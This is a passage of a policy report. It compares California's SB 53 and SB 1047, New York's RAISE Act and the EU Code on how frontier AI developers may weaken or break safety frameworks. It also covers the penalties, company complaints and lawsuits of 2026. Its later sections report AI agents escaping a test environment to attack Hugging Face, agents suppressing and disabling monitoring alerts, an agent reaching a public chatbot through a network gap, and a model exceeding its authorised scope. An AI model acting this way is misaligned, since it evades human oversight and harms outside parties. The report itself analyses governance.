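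The company might also want to replace the filter by selling the model only to 200 security firms that it has vetted. This could well be safer than releasing the model to everyone with a filter, but it is not what the company promised in its framework. Under SB 53 or the final RAISE Act, the company would have to amend the framework to stay within it. SB 1047 would also have held the company to its protocol "as written", though the protocol had to include a procedure for changing it. The Code is more flexible. Samwald and colleagues list restricted access among the measures that a signatory can take when a risk is unacceptable, and the chapter's opening principles give credit for other methods that achieve equal or better safety.

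The texts also differ on how the company may use the model while its engineers work on the filter. The company's own framework forbids only release. Under SB 53 and the final RAISE Act, the company's staff could use the model every day to write software, as long as the company sent the state its confidential summaries. SB 1047 and the June RAISE bill would have prohibited this if the risk was unreasonable, though the June bill would still have let the company use the model to test other frontier models. A signatory to the Code may not use the model at all until it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

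### Hold the model back

Every text allows the company to delay release, but under the state laws the public would largely be unaware of the delay, because the required public reports are due only on release. Under SB 1047, a company that withheld its model would not have had to file a signed statement about it. The EU's AI Office would know a little more from the forecasts in the company's framework.

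This secrecy makes it harder for companies to hold back dangerous models together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes some of the company's promises to delay depend on what its competitors are doing, and says that in many cases Anthropic will not have enough information to tell. If a rival were also holding back a dangerous model, no report under SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have to reveal it. Each company could then release its model, wrongly believing that the other was about to do so.

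### Rewrite the framework

Under SB 53, in the text on Counsel Stack, a large frontier developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. In the example, the company could delete the filter requirement on 1 April, release the model on 2 April and publish its reasons on 1 May. The section does not require it to give advance notice or wait for a reply. The Attorney General might argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published, so a change takes effect only once the public can read it, but the section does not settle this.

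SB 53 also sets no standard for the justification. "Our competitors already sell models like this" would be enough, if true. But the company could not safely invent a reason, because the law bans misleading statements. If the company wrote that new tests had shown the filter to be unnecessary, and it had run no such tests, the state could fine it.

New York's final act has the same 30-day rule. Its new office may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. That would alert officials to a change in a framework but would not let them reject it.

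Rewriting its protocol would have helped the company much less under the two stronger bills, because their bans on unreasonable risk did not depend on the protocol. SB 1047 would have required developers to publish a changed protocol within 30 days, but not to explain the change. The June RAISE bill would have required them to publish it again but set no deadline. Deleting the filter might have hurt the company in California, where a court deciding whether it had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of its rivals.

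A signatory to the EU Code must record how and why it changed its framework in a changelog, and give the AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of approving it. The framework must remain at least state-of-the-art, so the company would have to explain why a framework without the filter met that standard when the previous version had one. Officials could reasonably treat the old framework as evidence of what the company thought necessary.

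Anthropic has made the best-known rewrite so far. Until February 2026, it described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped that pledge. Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

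Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company's new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. GovAI found that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards. Stronger future safeguards, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations.

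Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to a delay in two situations, both involving a model that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It will also wait if all the competitors with such models can already make that argument and it cannot yet match them. The policy does not commit Anthropic to a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a delay would hurt Anthropic most. Version 3.1, published in April, clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but does not require it to.

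Version 3.0 has no threshold for the problem in the example. It covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Earlier versions mentioned cyber operations as a capability under assessment, and GovAI notes that Anthropic removed the reference without explanation. Anthropic may cover cyberattacks in the separate framework it wrote to comply with SB 53.

Because Anthropic keeps the two documents separate, SB 53's rule on publishing reasons may not have applied to the February rewrite, but Anthropic published its reasons anyway. Anthropic's own timing rule is stricter than California's because it requires the company to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect. SB 53's ban on misleading statements probably covers both documents, because it applies to any statement a frontier developer makes about how it manages catastrophic risk.

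The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that the danger had changed, and it had to acknowledge the adjustment publicly.

A company with a clause like this does not have to rewrite its framework. Suppose the company in the example had one, and a rival released an unprotected hacking model on 10 April. Once the company had met the clause's conditions, it could drop the filter and still comply with its framework, so California could not punish it for breaking a promise. Under the EU Code, it would still have to justify the risks of its own model as acceptable, and the rival's recklessness would not obviously help it do so.

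New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes danger from information that people can already find elsewhere, but it does not count another AI company's model as such a source. SB 1047 had a similar rule. A developer in New York therefore cannot argue that dangerous information from its model falls outside the law because a rival's model already provides it, but the act does not stop the developer from including that argument in its framework.

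### Break the framework and pay

If the company releases the model in April without the filter and without changing its framework, it breaks the law in both states. Kodama and Chen quote SB 53's penalty clause, which allows up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York's final act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as does the codified section in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026). The legislature had first set these limits at $10 million and $30 million, and Morrison Foerster notes that the cut brought New York closer to California.

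The table shows what the maximum fines would mean for the company in the example.

| | First violation | Share of $20 billion revenue | Each later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | $50 million | 0.25% | $150 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.005% | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million | 0.05% | $30 million |
| RAISE Act as final | $1 million | 0.005% | $3 million |
| AI Act | $600 million | 3% | $600 million |

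A company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about 26 minutes. It earns $600 million, or 3% of its revenue, the maximum under the AI Act, in 11 days. One extra day's revenue from an early release would cover California's maximum fine more than 50 times over. Even for the smallest company with the full duties, with revenue just above $500 million, $1 million is only 0.2% of a year's revenue. For a company that size, 3% would be about $15 million, close to the €15 million below which the AI Act's maximum fine cannot fall.

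SB 1047's percentages applied to the market price of the computing used to train the model, so its fines would have risen as companies spent more on training. New York's original $10 million and $30 million are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the cost above which both bills covered a model, so the two bills' fines would have been the same at that cost. For the $500 million model in the example, SB 1047's fines would have been five times as high.

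But SB 1047's fines were harder to impose because they required actual harm or an imminent threat, while New York's June bill required neither. California's Attorney General could fairly have argued that a hacking model sold to the public without safeguards was an imminent threat, but the company could have replied that nobody had yet misused it.

The total penalty depends on the number of violations as well as the maximum for each. In California, the company might commit three violations with a single release by breaking its framework, claiming to have followed it, and publishing a report that leaves out the missing filter. The penalty would be at most $3 million. In New York, it could reach $7 million if a court treated the last two as subsequent violations.

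An Attorney General might go further and count each day on the market as a new violation. In New York, penalties for 30 days could then reach $88 million. The wording of the state's act makes this difficult, though. Its registration section sets a penalty "for each day" without a proper filing, but its frameworks section doesn't, which suggests that the legislature did not intend a daily fine for breaking a framework.

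The biggest difference between the texts is whether the company can keep offering the model after it pays a fine. The penalty clauses in SB 53 and New York's act allow fines but not court orders, though New York's act preserves remedies under other laws, so its Attorney General might be able to get a court order that way. Under SB 1047 or the June RAISE bill, a court could have ordered the company to withdraw the model. SB 1047 would also have voided any contract that shifted the company's liability to its customers, and a court could have held the company's affiliates responsible if it had arranged its corporate structure to avoid paying. In the EU, the Commission can fine the company and restrict or recall the model.

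A company that breaks its framework in California or New York could face a lawsuit as well as a fine. New York's act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, but a business could still bring an ordinary negligence claim if a hacker used the model to break into its network. Its lawyers could show the jury that the developer had described the missing safeguard as necessary. The developer could blame the hacker, a defence the act explicitly preserves against claims of harm from a catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. A large company might worry more about such a lawsuit than about a $1 million fine.

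Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* grades SB 53 on a four-level scale against ten principles for governing AI. The law gets no top marks, scoring 2 ("partial") on security, transparency and cooperation, 1 ("vague") on five other principles, and 0 on data stewardship and explainability. The zeros are not very informative, since the legislature was not trying to regulate training data or make models easier to interpret. The 1s for safety and accountability are more relevant to the example because the analysis attributes them partly to the lack of a ban on deployment and of an independent audit. According to the analysis, SB 1047 would have scored higher on both principles.

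### Do enforceable promises make companies promise less?

Once a state can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, a strict framework carries a greater risk of fines than a vague one. The company's lawyers help decide the wording, so they may push for a vaguer next version.

Anthropic's early experience suggests that companies may loosen precise promises even when nobody can fine them for breaking those promises. In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of its first year under its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, replaced some test tasks without updating the policy, and left basic techniques out of some tests. In one area, its tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer it had promised. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and doubled the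 interval between tests to six months. If a law like SB 53 had applied, each lapse might have been a separate violation, though a three-day delay would hardly have justified the maximum fine.

There is less evidence that legal liability caused the larger retreat in 2026. Anthropic had been loosening its commitments before SB 53 existed. According to GovAI, the first version of its policy let it relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival that had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. It blamed competition when it dropped the pause pledge, which was not in the document it had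 written for California's regulators. A $1 million fine is also a weak motive for a company of that size.

A more plausible effect of the law is that companies put the promises they are sure they can keep in the framework that the state enforces, and their more ambitious aims in a voluntary policy. In version 3.0, Anthropic introduced a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". This may still be good for safety, since a company can set harder goals if it risks only embarrassment by missing them. But the public then mostly hears about goals that the state doesn't enforce.

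Supporters of SB 53's approach can reply that its 30-day rule deters companies from weakening their frameworks, because they must explain the changes publicly. Anthropic's case partly supports this, since its reasons were detailed enough for outsiders to dispute and some people lost trust in its commitments. GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, reacted rather negatively at first but became more positive as they studied the policy. They concluded that being honest about constraints was better than keeping promises the company would not follow in practice, and they thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused under the old policy. On that view, the rewrite weakened the policy less than it appeared to. But Anthropic knew it would face criticism and dropped the pledge anyway, so publicity did not stop the change.

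Having to give reasons also deters companies less when they can all give the same one. If a company weakens its framework because its rivals have weak ones, those rivals can cite its change when they weaken theirs, and each can publish an honest justification. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change in this way.

The EU's state-of-the-art requirement offers more protection against such a slide, because developers can't use rivals' weaker safety measures as an excuse. SB 1047 and the June RAISE bill would have protected against it by applying the same ban on unreasonable risk to every covered developer, whatever each had promised. Anthropic recommends something similar in the policy that dropped its pledge, writing that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all relevant frontier developers and decide whether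 their safety arguments are adequate.

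## Have these laws stopped or changed anything so far?

No public evidence shows that SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has stopped or delayed a model. SB 53 has changed what some of the largest developers publish and given outsiders a legal standard to hold them to. OpenAI halted some of its own work in August and September 2026. California and Florida have asked courts to restrain the company, but their claims rest on older, general laws.

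The laws are also new. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the Commission gained its enforcement powers that August, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

### What companies published to comply

Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a new document for regulators and kept their better-known policy alongside it. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compares it with the stricter Responsible Scaling Policy of the time and writes that the new framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. This is a critic's reading, since Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that has accused several AI companies of breaking their policies. But SB 53 would allow such a document, because the law requires only descriptions.

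OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, more than four months after California's law took effect. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI promises to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI also promises to place the model in one of three tiers for each risk and apply that tier's safeguards.

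Those are the four risks that the EU Code makes every signatory consider. The Code also requires tiers, which SB 53 does not, so OpenAI probably wrote one document for both regulators. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, the law (more likely the European one) led OpenAI to promise a test for a danger its voluntary policy had left out.

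SB 53 is less likely to be the reason for xAI's framework. xAI published the first full version in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed the law and six months after xAI's own deadline.

### Complaints that companies broke their own rules

Gallagher reports that xAI's framework barred the company from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so California could not have punished this. Under the current law, the case would depend on whether the framework contained an exception for coding models when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1.

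The first complaints under SB 53 came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The group argued that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the rating, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

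OpenAI's defence, which Fortune (2026) reported that month, was that the watchdog had misread a passage that OpenAI itself called "ambiguous". It argued that the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Gallagher answers that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the original wording clear, and that OpenAI admits it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, the condition it relied on to avoid the safeguards.

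Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that Anthropic's original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he does not believe the company gave in to it. SB 53 does not remove that pressure.

Google faced a similar accusation. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February it released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety evaluations before launch. A week after the Deep Think launch, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think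 was already running on the new model, which would explain the jump in the score. Even if that is right, Google's later statement suggests that it had tested the system.

The Midas Project's complaint of September 2026 alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times, by releasing a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them the tiers it had promised in May. Forlini found no mention of the tiers in the models' system cards, and no section matching any of the four categories. OpenAI did assess the models under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra Critical for cyberattack. But it released Astra only weeks after its agents had escaped a test environment, without publishing the kind of loss-of-control assessment it had committed to.

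OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer Frontier Governance Framework as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This defence treats the newer document as a guide for regulators rather than a promise about each model. But if that document is the framework that SB 53 requires, OpenAI has to comply with it. If the Preparedness Framework is the required one, it has to cover the risk of a model evading human control, and the Midas Project says that it doesn't.

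OpenAI may have a better answer if it assigned the tiers internally and had promised only to assign them, not to publish them. It would then have to explain why the public summaries that SB 53 requires at release left out the results for a risk the law names. If the state proved one violation per release, the penalty would be at most $3 million.

This complaint would make a better first case under SB 53 than the February one, because anyone can check whether a system card contains a tier, while deciding whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy requires an argument about tests. No lawsuit over the missing tiers appears to have followed. California did sue OpenAI two months later, but over a different matter.

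### California's case over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They said the company's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" put their states at imminent risk (City & State PA, 2026), and they thought it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. Pennsylvania joined the coalition (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), so the pressure came from beyond the states with AI safety laws.

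California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had opened a formal investigation of OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter that summarises a POLITICO report, lists the areas of law in which he was watching the wider industry: consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The list does not mention SB 53. Bonta also had separate power over OpenAI under a binding agreement the company signed when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. It applies only to OpenAI, but its terms are more specific than SB 53's requirements on internal governance.

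At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI for information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of an inquiry into several incidents. Bonta sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

Bonta's central allegation is that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment with too little oversight. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80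 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

**Is SB 53 in the lawsuit?** Neither of the lawsuit's two claims is under SB 53. The complaint's first page cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the same two claims. Bonta does not mention SB 53 in the complaint's introduction, where he sets out his case.

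SB 53 could still matter to the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices and the state can argue that breaking another law is also unfair competition. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which would violate SB 53 if those policies include its published framework. In the introduction, though, he uses the allegation to argue that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards.

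The state probably chose the two older laws for their remedies. SB 53 offers only a fine, whereas under the older laws the state is asking for court orders to change how OpenAI works, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. A public nuisance also only has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, while under SB 53 the state might have had to connect the attack to a catastrophic risk.

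The Unfair Competition Law, the route Bonta chose, carries smaller fines per violation than SB 53. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, compared with $80 million for 80 violations at SB 53's maximum. A court could reach a much larger total under the Unfair Competition Law if it counted differently, for example by the number of customers who received a misleading statement.

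In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objects that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has found. He points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI published after the attack. His press statement is not a legal defence and does not mention SB 53. No court has ruled on either claim.

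The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Bonta's office says it still lacks answers to detailed questions about the other incidents. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI may have published a great deal about one attack and little about the other 80 episodes.

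SB 53 was meant to reduce this kind of ignorance, but its reporting duty covers few incidents in which nobody is hurt. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack well within the 15 days the law would have allowed, so the deadline probably made no difference. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had since argued for rules that go beyond reporting.

A later episode comes closer to the kind of incident that SB 53 covers even without an injury, in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. Bonta said OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI may have reported the episode to the state, but such reports are confidential, so the public would not know.

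### Florida asks for a halt

Florida has no law like SB 53, but it has asked a court for a stronger order than SB 53 could support. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, after prosecutors reviewed ChatGPT conversations with the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. His office asked the court to end what it called deceptive practices and "a dangerous public nuisance". On 28 September he requested a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that he cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into other companies' servers and government websites.

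Most of Florida's requests concern children and misleading claims about ChatGPT, but one would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Even SB 1047 did not require prior approval. The proposed ban also has no danger threshold, so even a harmless model would need approval, which makes the ban closer to a licence than to an if-then rule.

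Uthmeier's main evidence is statements by OpenAI's own people, and he argues that the company has asked the government "to tie them to the mast". Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* lists several of the statements in the motion. Paul Christiano, a new board member, had written of "a meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Altman had told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" unless it could make an extremely strong case that people would keep control of them. These warnings support the state's case, but using them in court gives executives a reason to say less in future, and much of what the public knows about the risks comes from such warnings.

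Even if Florida wins, the ruling might not affect OpenAI's training. Tom's Hardware notes that the consumer-protection provision cited in the motion allows an injunction "effective throughout the state", and OpenAI could train its models elsewhere. The only ruling so far seems to be procedural. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in mid-September that a federal judge had returned it. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from late October, mentions the request for an injunction but no decision on it.

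### The EU's requests for information

The European Commission sent requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining its enforcement powers. The Commission can use such requests to obtain unpublished company documents, but a request does not mean that the company has broken the law, and it does not stop the company from releasing a model.

The AI Office may still know more than California about the missing tiers. OpenAI signed the Code, so if it offers Astra in the EU and has followed its commitments, the office should already have a loss-of-control assessment that the public has not seen. If OpenAI's report to the office also lacks these tiers, the Commission could question the company about it directly, without first going to court.

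### What made OpenAI stop?

OpenAI halted work at least twice in 2026, and reportedly shelved a release. The table sets these decisions beside the legal steps.

| 2026 | Legal step | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June | Florida sues | |
| July | | Discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| August | State attorneys general write to Altman; the Commission requests information late in the month | Pauses some training for two weeks |
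| Early September | California's investigation is under way | Begins releasing Astra |
| 25 September | | Reports that its most capable models remain paused |
| 28 September | Florida requests an injunction | Press reports that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| End of September | California serves its subpoena | |
| 16 November | California sues | |

On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The August pause has the closest connection to an if-then framework, because OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and that rating would require safeguards during development.

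The September complaint is evidence against the idea that the threat of a fine under SB 53 gave OpenAI another reason to follow its framework. OpenAI appears to have followed its voluntary policy closely for Astra while leaving the tiers out of the document it wrote for regulators. A company acting mainly out of fear of California's Attorney General would probably have done the reverse, because publishing four tiers costs far less than delaying a training run.

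In September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the controls on its network access. Pusateri said the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. He said governments had an important role in setting standards, but he did not attribute the pause to any existing law. Tom's Hardware described the pause as "OpenAI's own call".

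Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That behaviour does not in itself show that the model reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack, which concerns what a model is able to do. OpenAI could have made the same decision for commercial reasons, because customers are unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

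Some of the legal actions came too late to explain the pauses. Florida's motion and California's subpoena both came after the September pause, and the Commission's requests came after OpenAI had announced the August pause. But OpenAI knew by August that a group of attorneys general suspected it of breaking the law, and by September that California was investigating. Its lawyers may well have advised that another escape would make a lawsuit harder to defend against. If so, the threat came from general consumer protection and data privacy laws, which would have applied even without SB 53.

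Publicity is at least as good an explanation. OpenAI's agents had attacked a well-known company, its own staff were warning about loss of control, and Altman was about to speak, or had just spoken, to the Security Council about the danger. Carrying on would have been embarrassing whatever the law required. Publicity also explains Anthropic's delay in November better than the law does, since Amodei announced it in the same post where he called for regulators to have the power to impose such halts.

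SB 53 does not require OpenAI to announce when it resumes training, or to show anyone beforehand that the new safeguards work. Unless a court orders otherwise, OpenAI decides when to end its pause and how much to tell the public about it.

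## Why did SB 53 and the RAISE Act become law when SB 1047 did not?

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act probably became law mainly because they required much less of AI companies than SB 1047 had. By late 2025, Newsom also had an expert report to rely on, companies were reporting more dangerous capabilities, and the federal government was threatening to override state AI laws. These changes made it easier for a governor to sign some law on frontier AI, but they don't explain why neither law bans dangerous releases.

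California's legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53 by large margins, and New York's also passed the first RAISE bill by a large margin, so legislative opposition does not explain why SB 1047 failed. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill both banned releasing unreasonably risky models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul signed the RAISE bill only after lawmakers had agreed to replace the ban.

### Who fought SB 1047, and over what

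SB 1047 divided Democrats as well as the technology industry. On 15 August 2024, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom with concerns about the bill. Four days later, two of them asked the speaker of the state Assembly not to approve the amended version. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) considered AI safety an unsolved technical problem and thought standards and tests were too immature to support such a restrictive law. They also doubted that the bill would keep dangerous models from weapon-makers, because someone in another state could still release a modified model on the internet. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons.

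Lofgren and Eshoo did like the bill's public computing cluster, whistleblower protections and new public reporting duties. SB 53, which Newsom signed 13 months after their letter, has versions of all three.

OpenAI objected mainly to a state doing the regulating. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August that weapons of mass destruction were a matter of national security, and that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts. It was content with state laws on deepfakes and biased hiring. It also repeated Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California, which she had made in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats published two weeks earlier.

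Meta objected that SB 1047 created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and imposed unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but feared that it would harm the open-source community. Local News Matters (2024) reported that Google had written to lawmakers opposing the bill, and that the start-up incubator Y Combinator and more than 130 founders had warned that its "vague language" could "kill California tech". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, and investors feared that its thresholds would change until they covered small companies.

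Of the leading developers, Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It worried that a state agency could set binding rules for auditors, and that the Attorney General could seek court orders before any harm occurred. It did not list the release ban among its concerns, but if the Attorney General could not seek such orders, the state would have had little means of enforcing the ban before harm occurred.

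### Who changed position

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Saw benefits as likely to outweigh costs | Endorsed it | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Supported it only after Newsom had signed | Signed |
| Google | Criticised it | Not on the committee's list of supporters or opponents | Signed |
| Meta | Criticised it | Not on the committee's list of supporters or opponents | Refused to sign |

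OpenAI moved furthest. In August 2025, its chief global affairs officer asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, warned that conflicting state rules would help China. He was offering to accept the Code, which contains a conditional halt, in place of a state bill without one, so the halt was evidently not OpenAI's main worry. OpenAI was about to sign the Code anyway, so a California law that accepted it would have added almost nothing to the company's duties.

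OpenAI began supporting SB 53 after it became law, and backed New York's and Illinois's versions. On 21 August 2026, two years to the day after its letter opposing SB 1047, it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack a month earlier had not triggered the law's reporting duties. Nathan Calvin, who had followed OpenAI's dealings over the bill, welcomed the request but found the company's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny".

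Anthropic's change of position is harder to interpret. In 2024, Anthropic warned in a letter that transparency alone would let companies declare "very weak" safety practices and face only public disapproval, and it suggested stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. A year later it endorsed SB 53, which adds no such liability. SB 53 goes beyond public disapproval by letting the state fine companies that break their own frameworks. But a company can avoid those fines by following a very weak framework, so much of the problem Anthropic raised in 2024 remains.

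Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 and praised it for using disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Dario Amodei told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because requiring precise tests would have been too rigid. The final text of SB 1047 left the choice of tests to developers, and Anthropic itself had told Newsom in 2024 that the details of the safety protocols were "up to" the companies, so neither remark describes that text well. The criticism fits the earlier drafts better, under which a new state division would have issued guidance backed by penalties.

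Anthropic had also predicted in 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years. Just over two years later, in November 2026, Amodei proposed that regulators should be able to block dangerous models.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in Manhattan in 2026. The main group funding opposition to him was Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among those who launched it in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It wanted Congress, not the states, to regulate AI. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) reported that the group had opposed the first RAISE bill, accepted the modified version, and still described Bores as extreme.

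Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival network, Public First, whose head said it had already raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations. By the end of the race, pro-safety groups had spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the race as a contest between the two companies. This simplifies OpenAI's role, because Leading the Future's money came from OpenAI's president and investors, and OpenAI itself supported the final RAISE Act.

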